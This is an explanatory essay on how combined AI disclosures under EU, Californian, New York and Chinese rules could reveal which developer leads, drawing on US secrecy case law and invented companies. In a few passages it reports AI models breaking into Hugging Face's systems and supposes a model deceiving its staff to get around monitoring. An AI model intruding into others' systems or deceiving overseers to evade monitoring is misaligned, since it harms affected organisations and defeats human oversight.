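# The mosaic effect across overlapping AI disclosure laws

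## What is the mosaic effect, and what would a rival want to learn?

The mosaic effect is the gain in knowledge from combining pieces of information that each reveal little alone. Intelligence analysts rely on it, and American government lawyers have used it to argue for secrecy. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because the companies that build the most powerful AI models have to report on them to authorities in Europe, China and a growing number of American states. Each authority asks for different facts, many of them approximate, and sets its own reporting dates. Someone who collected all the reports might work out which company leads in AI, by how much, and whether the lead is growing, even though no authority meant to reveal this.

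In an invented example, a company called Larkfield releases its latest AI model in March. In May, the county where Larkfield is building a data centre gives it permission to draw 150 megawatts of electricity from 1 July. In October, Larkfield publishes an amended safety plan, as the law requires, with a note that its next model will need tighter security than the last. None of these facts would seem worth classifying on its own.

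But a reader can combine them with some arithmetic. Suppose an AI chip takes about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Then 150 megawatts will run 100,000 chips, which can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations (a 3 followed by 26 zeros) between the start of July and the end of September. The March release suggests the engineers were free to start on something new by the summer, and the October note suggests the new model already exists and staff have begun to test it. So Larkfield has probably just trained a model with up to 3 × 10^26 operations, and will probably release it around the new year. This conclusion appears in none of the three documents, and it may be false, since the electricity may go to serving customers of the old model, or the lawyers may simply have tidied up the safety plan.

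### Effect and doctrine

The usual definition comes from the legal scholar David Pozen. In the abstract of his 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, reprinted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he writes that items "individually of limited or no utility to their possessor" become significant when combined, because combining them shows how they relate. Similarly, in the Larkfield case, a permit that starts on 1 July means little until one compares it with a release in March and a safety note in October.

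None of the pieces has to be secret. Marion Royal, program director of the US government's open-data site Data.gov, used "mosaic effect" for very large collections of wholly unclassified data, which people can recombine in ways nobody foresaw (Route Fifty, *Worried about security?*, 2014).

The same phrase also serves as a legal argument. Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the idea is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. Here "mosaic effect" means the fact, and "mosaic doctrine" means the argument that a government may withhold a harmless item because of what it would reveal in combination with others. One can accept the effect and still distrust the doctrine, as Pozen roughly does. He considers the theory essentially valid but complains that American agencies have applied it in ways that nobody could prove wrong.

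### Training compute and coarse disclosure

Most of these rules apply to a developer because of its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on a number with a decimal point. It measures total operations, not operations per second. The totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten. 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much. One of Larkfield's chips would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while all 100,000 working together would need 29 days.

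The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose AI associates 10^23 FLOP with a model of one billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a hundred times as much, is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties (European Commission, 2025). California's threshold for the most powerful models is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's.

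A frontier developer is a company that trains the most powerful general-purpose models. California law defines it as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or who has begun training one and intends to exceed that threshold (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The total includes later training on top of the original run, so a developer can cross the threshold by improving an old model. New York uses the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's published text. Both states put their heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

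A coarse disclosure places a fact within a wide range, period or category without giving its exact value. "More than 10^26 FLOP" is one example, since it covers both a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and one trained with 5 × 10^27, about 45 times as much. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered, and each listing will disclose two coarse facts, one about the developer's revenue and one about its compute. Rivals will learn nothing new from this about a famous company. But the definition of a large frontier developer covers training that has only begun, so an unfamiliar name on the list could be the first public sign of a project.

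California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify that it falls under them. This helps catch a developer who stays quiet, but outsiders can also learn something from a definition they can check.

### Lead information

A rival would want lead information, which means facts about which developer is ahead, by how much, and how fast the gap is changing. An observer can know one of these without knowing the others.

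The ranking is the order in which the developers stand. The gap is the distance between two of them, often measured in time. If a second invented company, Osmere, reaches in January the level that Larkfield reached the previous May, the gap is eight months. The rate of change is how much the gap grows or shrinks over a given period. If Osmere is only five months behind a year later, the gap has closed by three months in a year, and at that pace Osmere would draw level after another 20 months. The ranking stayed the same during that year, so someone who followed only the ranking would not have seen that Osmere was catching up.

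The rate of change is also by far the hardest of the three to learn, because it is the difference between two gaps and takes on the errors of both. Suppose an observer can estimate each gap to within two months. The first gap then lies between six and ten months, and the second between three and seven. The gap may have narrowed by as much as seven months or widened by as much as one. An observer can therefore know roughly how far behind Osmere is without knowing whether it is catching up. The timing of disclosures matters as well as their content, partly because estimating a rate requires at least two dated points, and a report that arrives every few months provides a series of them.

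All three parts depend on what one measures. Training compute is a fairly poor measure of ability, since a company with better methods gets more out of the same number of operations. Release dates can also mislead, because a developer can finish a model and keep it in-house for months. So a company might lead on compute, trail on released products, and lead again on the models its own staff use. A competitor planning a launch probably cares most about the gap in products, while a government deciding how much to spend on chips would care more about compute and the rate of change.

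### Who is looking

Two kinds of observer matter here, and they differ in what they can get hold of.

A competitor has only lawful public sources, such as company websites, government registers, building and electricity permits, the press, and the developer's product, which the competitor can pay for and test. An intelligence service can use all of these and may also steal information from the developer or the authority the developer reports to.

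So the confidential filings matter far more to an intelligence service than to a competitor. Such filings already exist. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has received information from developers since 2025, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. California's lawmakers evidently had theft in mind when they ordered the state's Office of Emergency Services to protect reports about a developer's internal use of its models from unauthorised access and restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

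The intelligence service has the most access to the filings, but it may not gain more from them than other observers, because it is also likely to know the most without them. If it has a source inside Larkfield, for example, it may already have the training schedule, and a regulator's coarse summary would then be worth very little to it.

### The regimes in December 2026

A disclosure regime is one authority's set of rules on what AI developers must publish or file, and when. The four most important regimes stand as follows on 6 December 2026.

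- The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine those who breach them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini set out in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).
- California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to a comparison of frontier AI laws by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.
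- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date given in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), and the state has already opened registration for large developers, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
- China's filing system is in operation, with 1,245 generative AI services on file by 31 October 2026, 133 of them added in September and October, by the count in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

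The list of laws is still growing. Illinois has passed one much like California's. METR expects it to take effect on 1 January 2027, and its rules on safety frameworks and outside audits to follow a year later. John Bailey groups Illinois with California and New York in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Existing rules are also still changing. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the EU, developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

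China's filing duty is the exception because it depends on whether a service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, not on training compute. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a provider has to file twice, once for the algorithm and once for the generative AI service. More than a thousand services are on file, so most can hardly involve frontier AI, and an observer would have to pick out the few that do.

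### When a combination counts

As Pozen pointed out in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*, "Humans always make mosaics when they receive information." If every inference from two documents counted as a mosaic effect, the term would be useless, and a warning about it would apply to any disclosure rule. Two tests limit what counts as a mosaic effect.

The *single-document test* requires that the combination narrow the observer's estimate more than the best single document does. The *baseline test* requires that it narrow the estimate more than the baseline does. The baseline is what the observer would know about a developer without the mandatory disclosures, and it includes press reports, satellite pictures, job advertisements and anything the company chooses to publicize.

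In the Larkfield example, it is now October, and the observer wants to know when the next model will come out. Larkfield's past releases have been seven to thirteen months apart. The new data centre started operating on 1 July, and the observer estimates that training and testing will take five to thirteen months. Larkfield has also released a model within three months of every earlier amendment to its safety plan.

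| What the observer uses | Possible release months | Width |
|---|---|---|
| March release | October to April | 7 months |
| Electricity permit | December to August | 9 months |
| Amended safety plan | October to January | 4 months |
| Release and permit | December to April | 5 months |
| All three | December to January | 2 months |

The best single document leaves four months open and the combination leaves two, so the combination passes the single-document test. Only the safety plan exists because of an AI disclosure law, so the other two pieces form the baseline for the baseline test. Larkfield would have announced its March release anyway, and the county would have issued the permit to a steelworks too. The baseline leaves five months open. Adding the plan cuts that to two, so the combination also passes the baseline test.

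Small changes to the facts would make this example fail. If a newspaper had reported in September that the release was due in December or January, the baseline would already have been a two-month window, and the safety plan would have added nothing. Rewriting the disclosure law would then hide nothing. If the safety plan itself had given January as the release date, the combination would have failed the single-document test. That would be an ordinary leak, and the remedy would be to fix the safety plan.

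A narrow estimate can still be wrong. If the new data centre only serves customers, Larkfield may have trained its model elsewhere and may release it in November, outside the two months the observer settled on. The observer would then be more confident than before, despite being worse informed. Narrowing the range counts as knowledge only if the true answer is still inside it, and the observer usually can't check that until afterwards.

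The answers can also differ from case to case. The same filings might help a competitor estimate the gap more precisely but reveal nothing new about the ranking, which everyone already knew. They might add nothing for an intelligence service that had already read the company's email.

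## How did secrecy law come to treat harmless facts as dangerous in combination?

The mosaic doctrine began as a reason for American judges to defer to the government on official secrets. It developed through four court cases, all of which the government won. By 2003 it also covered a list of names that the government did not claim was classified.

### A memoir and some telegrams

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and signed a promise not to reveal classified information without permission. After he left, he published a novel about a spy agency, criticised the CIA in a magazine, and sent publishers an article about his experiences and an outline for a book. To enforce his promise, the government asked a court to make him submit his writing for approval before publication. The case did not involve a request for records. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth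 Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a contract could bar a former employee from disclosing material that was classified and not already public.

The passage that later courts kept quoting dealt with a side issue, whether judges should check that the CIA had classified information properly. The court thought they should not. "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view, it wrote, and judges cannot learn enough about foreign intelligence to have that view. The court never applied this idea to any particular sentence of Marchetti's. One of the three judges, Craven, objected to ruling out review entirely. He would have let judges review a classification, but they would have presumed it was reasonable unless the challenger proved otherwise.

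Congress soon went further than Craven. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) makes federal records public unless one of nine exemptions applies, and Exemption 1 covers classified records. As Schulhofer recounts in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*, Congress amended the act in 1974, over President Ford's veto, so that courts would decide for themselves whether an agency had classified a record properly. But Congress also expected courts to give "substantial weight" to the agency's sworn statements. Most courts came to rely on those statements so heavily that, in Schulhofer's view, they now apply the weaker test Congress had rejected.

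The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, used the word "mosaic" in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without a warrant. When they asked whether it had, the defence secretary refused to answer. He relied on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit to protect national security.

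The court explained how a foreign government could combine several yes-or-no answers, each of which seems to reveal little. Suppose three of the plaintiffs had contacted the same embassy, two by cable through London and one by cable through Paris. If the NSA confirmed intercepting the first two cables and denied intercepting the third, the embassy would know to send everything through Paris. The court upheld the privilege, which left the plaintiffs unable to prove their case.

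This is a good mosaic argument, but it works less well for SHAMROCK, one of the two NSA programmes at issue. A Senate committee had already revealed that the NSA received copies of virtually all telegrams entering or leaving the United States under SHAMROCK, so confirming that it had one plaintiff's telegrams would have revealed very little. The trial judge had ordered the government to answer about SHAMROCK for roughly this reason, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that order. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, accused his colleagues of a "willing suspension of disbelief." In the terms used for AI disclosures, his objection was that they had not applied the baseline test.

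### Professors and detainees

Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA paid for MKULTRA, a research programme on controlling human behaviour in which researchers gave some subjects LSD without their knowledge. In 1977 a lawyer, John Sims, and a doctor, Sidney Wolfe, filed a FOIA request to find out who had done the research. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts, and named the 59 institutions that agreed to be identified. It withheld the names of 21 other institutions and of all the researchers.

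The Department of Justice argued that hiding a source's name is not enough if a hostile intelligence service can infer it from apparently innocuous facts. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The researchers counted as protected "intelligence sources", and someone who knew the project and learned that a university had taken part could often deduce which of its researchers was involved. This is plausible because the proposals were already public and a university might have had only one professor working on a given subject.

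Justice Marshall agreed with the result but called the class of protected information "boundless". He pointed out that the CIA had once classified the researchers' names, later chose to declassify them, and refused to reclassify them when the trial court gave it the chance. The CIA relied instead on a different law, which protects intelligence sources and methods, and so avoided having to show that releasing the names would do any damage.

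The fourth case extended the doctrine beyond intelligence work. In October 2001 the Center for National Security Studies and other groups asked the Justice Department for the names, lawyers, and charges of everyone it had detained in its investigation of the September 11 attacks, along with the dates and places of their arrest and release. The groups cited press reports that detainees had been mistreated. The government had held more than 700 people on immigration charges alone. It argued that although one name might mean little, the full list would let terrorists work out the course of the investigation. The trial judge ordered the release of the names. She held that mosaic arguments apply only under Exemption 1, and that the exemption the government was using, for law enforcement records, requires an individual assessment.

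In the D.C. Circuit's *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), two of the three judges reversed the district judge. They held that the danger to national security matters, not which exemption the government cites. They reasoned that al Qaeda would generally know where its members had been in September 2001, so a complete list of detainees would show it which of them the government had found and where investigators were looking. Detention dates would show how the investigation had progressed. Even the lawyers' names could stay secret, because reporters might contact the lawyers and rebuild the list. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'* (2004).

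Judge Tatel dissented. He had no doubt that the government could withhold some of the information, but he objected that it had treated all the detainees alike, although its own official conceded that some knew nothing useful. He questioned how al Qaeda could benefit from learning the name of someone it had never heard of. The majority suggested that such a person might have attended the same mosque as a hijacker. Tatel replied that if so, the government should say so under oath rather than leave the court to guess.

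He also objected that the government had lumped every kind of fact together. In a sworn statement, the government said that names combined with places and dates of arrest would reveal the investigation's direction, but it didn't say whether the dates alone would. It gave no reason for withholding release dates, which would have shown how long people had been locked up. The mosaic might also mislead terrorists. If the government had detained two people in Detroit but questioned a thousand in Chicago, a list of detainees would point them to the wrong city.

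### The compilation rule

The executive branch has a stricter rule for its own officials. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets them classify a group of unclassified items together only if the group reveals an additional relationship between the items. That relationship must itself meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

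Those standards are fairly demanding on paper. As Perlin (2020) explains in *Defense and Deference*, an authorised official must determine that disclosure could be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

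Suppose the records of three fuel deliveries to three ports are each unclassified, but together they reveal the route of a naval patrol. An official could classify the records as a set because they reveal this route, but not merely because somebody might one day find a pattern in them. The requirement that no single item already reveal the relationship serves the same purpose as the single-document test.

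The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, an undated guide to the law, calls this the current governing order. But a president can replace it by signing a new one, so anyone relying on section 1.7(e) should check that no later order has superseded it.

### Why critics distrust the doctrine

In Pozen's account, reprinted by Free Government Information, the mosaic doctrine went years without changing until agencies began to assert it more aggressively after September 2001. Pozen accepts the theory but finds the agencies' use of it unfalsifiable, overbroad, open to abuse and in tension with FOIA. He wants judges to examine mosaic claims more closely, though he admits that precedent is against him.

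The mosaic argument is unfalsifiable because a requester could refute it only by showing that no enemy holds any other fact that would make the requested one revealing, which nobody can show. Another appeals court's reasoning, in a dispute over closed immigration hearings, would make any hearing unsafe to open. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* notes that the court reasoned that what the government said at a hearing could help terrorists, and that what it left out could also help them by revealing what investigators had not yet discovered.

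Courts have let agencies use mosaic arguments to withhold too much. Schulhofer describes a case from around 1980 in which the CIA refused to reveal what it had paid in legal fees. The court admitted that the danger was not apparent, but compared the figure to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle that might help identify a covert transaction when combined with "other small leads". In 2005 another court accepted a similar argument about the CIA's total budget for 1947. A third court let the agency withhold everything it had collected from public sources, because an official sorting through it might miss a clue that a foreign service would catch. That argument would justify withholding practically any document, because an official's failure to see a danger becomes a reason for secrecy.

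Jaffer's distinction between the mosaic as a description and as an argument helps explain how this happened. Jaffer identifies three things governments have used the theory to justify: withholding information, silencing people who would otherwise be free to speak, and collecting information that people would otherwise keep private. Marchetti's case was about silencing, and the other three were about withholding. Pieces of information can be combined in all four cases, but that does not settle any of them. Settling them also requires knowing who could combine the pieces, what they would learn and what they would do with it.

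The mosaic argument can also support individuals against the government. One appeals court held that tracking a car by GPS for nearly a month was a search under the Constitution, because the journeys together reveal details of a person's life that no single journey does. Just Security argues that if the government may protect its own scattered facts on this basis, individuals should be able to protect theirs from the government.

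### Can judges see enough?

The courts reply that they can't judge the danger better than the agencies can. In the MKULTRA case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the CIA's director is familiar with "the whole picture" and judges are not. This argument has some merit, because a fact's significance depends on other facts, and a judge who spends most of the year on other kinds of cases is unlikely to know them. Wrongly releasing a list is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding one, because a court can release a withheld list later but can't make a released one secret again.

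But the director doesn't see the whole picture either. The danger of releasing a fact depends on what the adversary already knows, and an agency has to guess at that. The detainees' supporters argued that terrorist groups probably knew which of their members were in custody, and the D.C. Circuit answered that it had "no way of assessing that likelihood." Officials may well have known more about this than the judges did, but the judges should have asked them to explain, precisely because they couldn't assess the likelihood themselves.

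The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that explaining why a fact is dangerous can itself reveal sensitive information. Courts can already avoid this problem by hearing the explanation in private. The judges in the telegram case read classified statements before they ruled, and Tatel suggested doing the same in the detainee case.

There is also evidence that courts often defer to the government even when it offers little justification. In Perlin's study of Exemption 1 cases, courts upheld the government's claims 76.2% of the time when its submissions were substandard, and the quality of its sworn statements made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. The study covers classified records in general, not just mosaic claims, and some of the badly argued claims were presumably right. Still, if judges were deferring to expertise, one would expect careful explanations to succeed more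 often than boilerplate ones. Perlin also describes a 1981 *Washington Post* request for records on the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed expert examined a sample of the withheld records and questioned whether some of them should be withheld. The Defense Department then reviewed the records again and released some, including the text of an Associated Press news report.

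### A standard for mosaic claims

The compilation rule and Tatel's dissent together suggest a better test. Whoever invokes the mosaic effect should have to say which facts combine and where the other facts come from, what they reveal together that none reveals alone, who could plausibly combine them, and what damage would follow. Perlin proposes that agencies also report the probability that disclosure will cause damage.

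Three of the claims above look like this when set out in full:

| Claim | Pieces | Inference | Observer | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegrams | A yes or no for each plaintiff | Which circuits the NSA monitors | A foreign government in touch with several plaintiffs | It switches to other circuits |
| MKULTRA | A university's name and the published grant proposals | Which researcher did the work | A foreign intelligence service | Sources are exposed and others refuse to help |
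| Detainees | All the names, and al Qaeda's knowledge of its own members | Which members the government has found | Al Qaeda | Those still free evade capture |

The claim about legal fees can't be set out this way because it specifies one piece but not the other leads or the transaction they would expose.

A claim that names all four parts may still be wrong, but it is specific enough to dispute. SHAMROCK's critics could answer that the Senate had already published the inference. The detainee claim is sound for the names of al Qaeda members but not for those of strangers, because al Qaeda's knowledge of its own members tells it nothing about a stranger. A court applying the standard could have withheld the members' names and released the strangers'.

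In the Larkfield example, the company's complaint would fail if it said only that publishing its safety plan would "expose its roadmap". It could instead say that the amended plan, read with the March release and the electricity permit, narrows the window for its next release from five months to two, that Osmere can read all three documents, and that Osmere would use this information to launch first. A regulator could then check whether the permit is public and whether the arithmetic is right, and ask whether Osmere could move its launch.

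### Where AI disclosure differs

Parts of the doctrine apply quite well to AI disclosure. Readers can draw inferences in the same way, including from negative answers. If a register is supposed to list every large frontier developer, a reader also learns something about the companies missing from it. Official confirmation matters too. The Fourth Circuit held that rumour and speculation about a secret are not the same as its disclosure. Likewise, a rival who has read a rumour about a developer's training run may act with more confidence once the developer confirms it in a document the law requires to be truthful.

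The differences are larger, though. The doctrine mostly lets a government refuse to release its own records, while AI laws compel private companies to produce documents and often to publish them. A company that makes a mosaic argument has an obvious commercial motive for secrecy. It also can't claim the deference that courts give the executive branch because of its constitutional responsibility for national security. The compilation rule normally wouldn't help either, because the order covers only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls. A report that a developer sends to California or the EU usually falls outside it, although AI laws may have their own exemptions from public-records requests.

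The courts' argument about the whole picture applies least well to AI. They assumed that an agency sees more of the picture than an outsider does, but with AI no single authority sees every piece. California receives the filings made under its law, and the EU's AI Office receives those made under European law. A developer knows everything it has filed but not what its rivals have filed in confidence, and lead information depends on comparing developers. Someone who collects the public documents from every regime may therefore see more of the public mosaic than any of the officials who required them.

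This also weakens the doctrine's only remedy, withholding a piece of information. When the CIA kept a university's name secret, it could be reasonably confident that no other government would publish it. If California withheld a fact about Larkfield's next model on mosaic grounds, New York could still publish it a week later.

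## What must developers report, to whom, and on what dates?

If New York can publish a fact that California withholds, the exact information each authority collects and when it collects it both matter. The EU's rules apply earliest, sometimes before a model's training has begun. California and New York require regular reports about models that a developer uses only in-house, while China's filings cover services for the public. None of the four regimes requires developers to tell the public how much compute they used.

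### The EU's notification and its missing list

The first filing for a model is a notification to the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must send it within two weeks of the day the model meets the test for systemic risk or the day it becomes known that it will. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the test. A company that has reserved 100,000 chips for three months knows before training starts that it will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the two weeks can run out before then.

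The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the test. For most developers that probably means an estimate of training compute. Developers can also argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that its developer hasn't reported, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

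The threshold is becoming outdated, because as more models pass it, a notification reveals less about who is at the frontier. Bertuzzi (April 2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

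The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether it has done so. Its page on Article 52 linked to no such list in late October 2026. In September, the Commission also declined to say which model versions are available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the news site heise.

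Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that never go on sale. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an internal research model played the largest confirmed part. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) treats the exclusion as a loophole that could leave such models outside the EU's rules. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models kept in-house may still be covered. Until someone settles this, a developer could plausibly claim that it need not notify the Commission of a model it doesn't plan to release.

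### Frameworks and forecasts

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains what the AI Act's duties mean in practice. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter requires each signatory to write a framework describing how it assesses and reduces the systemic risks of its models. Larkfield's safety plan is a document of this kind.

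The signatory's own management must approve, or "confirm," its framework no later than four weeks after the signatory notifies the Commission and no later than two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The signatory must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must do the same for every update, including a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why.

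The framework comes closest of all the documents in the four regimes to stating lead information outright. For each risk that a signatory sorts into tiers of severity, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If Larkfield divides the risk of cyberattacks into three tiers, for example, and its best model is in the second, it must estimate in its framework when it will have a model in the third. Larkfield could give a range, such as April to December 2027, or probabilities, such as 30% by June and 80% by December. Either way, it must give its assumptions and explain how uncertain the estimate is.

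These forecasts are hard to compare because each developer defines its own tiers. Larkfield's third tier may correspond to Osmere's second. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the regime as a whole relies too much on developers' own criteria for the AI Office to compare developers easily. The forecasts also cover only dangerous abilities, so a company could be well ahead in commercial products without expecting to reach a new tier soon. Under the Code, all information about future plans is subject to change, so missing a forecast does not break a commitment.

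When signatories make their forecasts, the Code lets them take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that they produce with other developers. Their taskforce discussed aggregation in March 2026. It met again on 17 July to discuss model safety, systemic risk management and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A shared forecast alone would reveal little about a developer's own progress, but the Code also requires each developer to justify the estimate for its own models.

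### The model report

The model report is the longest of the EU filings. A signatory must give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes at a high level the model's architecture, training method and data, and how these differ from those of the developer's other models. It also includes the results of all relevant safety tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable.

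The report must also describe, at a high level, the techniques and assets the developer intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how the developer's future models may differ in what they can do. It must include anything that materially changes the risk landscape. The Code's examples include new architectures that use compute much more efficiently, and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. (A scaling law relates a model's performance to something like its size or training compute.) A competitor would probably find this forward-looking information more useful than the safety tests.

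The developer must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as a suitable reference model. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the case for its safety, it must update the report before customers get the changed version. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver a report up to 15 business days late if the developer immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the risk landscape.

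### The EU's other documents

Every developer of a general-purpose model must use a standard template to publish a summary of its training content, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so this duty applies to far more companies than the model report does. It takes effect when a model goes on the market, according to the Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

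Some filings have no fixed date because developers make them only when the AI Office asks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers around the world received one, but Huxiu notes that the Commission did not publish a full list. Signatories of the Code must also keep a detailed description of each model's architecture ready for the AI Office for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

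### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires less technical detail than the EU's Code but makes developers publish more of it. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

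A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or a model that escapes control. Most large developers already publish a "system card" describing each new model, and the law lets them put the required information there.

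Large developers must also publish a framework covering ten topics, including how they decide whether a model is dangerous, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. They must review it at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Unlike signatories of the EU's Code, they don't have to forecast when their models will become more dangerous.

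The internal-use summary covers models the public may never have seen. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. The developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain, so one company might describe each unreleased model and another might write a page about its safeguards.

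Developers also have some say over when a new transparency report is due. The duty applies to substantially modified versions of existing models, but each large developer explains in its own framework what counts as substantial. If Larkfield and Osmere made the same improvement to their models, one might publish a report and the other might not. The EU has a similar problem because, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the Commission's guidelines offer only indicative criteria for when a modification creates a new model.

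California has no equivalent of the EU's notification. A company that starts training a frontier model doesn't have to inform the state.

### New York and Illinois

The text published by the New York State Senate copies much of California's law word for word, including the contents of the transparency report and the 30-day rule for frameworks. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the framework's topics, and to get the state's agreement if they want a different schedule for their internal-use summaries. Developers must send those summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

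New York also requires a disclosure statement, which California doesn't. A large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement listing the developer's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded one need only list owners of 50% or more, so a developer that goes public will have much less to disclose. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes.

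The office may consider adding reporting duties if they would help safety and transparency. The law suggests some, such as reporting information gathered after an incident. New York's list of documents may therefore change.

Illinois's law, SB 315, sets incident-reporting deadlines like New York's and requires large developers to renew their disclosure statements every year. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether these developers have followed the law's procedures. The developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

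### Incident reports

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines, and in the EU the deadline depends on the harm. A signatory of the Code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the chain of events and the response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

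California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe one has happened. Both states require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The states' standard reports are much shorter than the EU's and give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

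The regimes also define incidents differently. Suppose thieves copy the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of Larkfield's newest model, and nobody gets hurt. The Code gives Larkfield five days to report the theft to the AI Office. In California and New York, theft of the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so Larkfield would probably have nothing to file. If the model instead deceived Larkfield's staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, both states would require a report even if the deception had not yet caused harm. Under the Code, the fixed deadlines apply only if the deception led to one of the listed harms.

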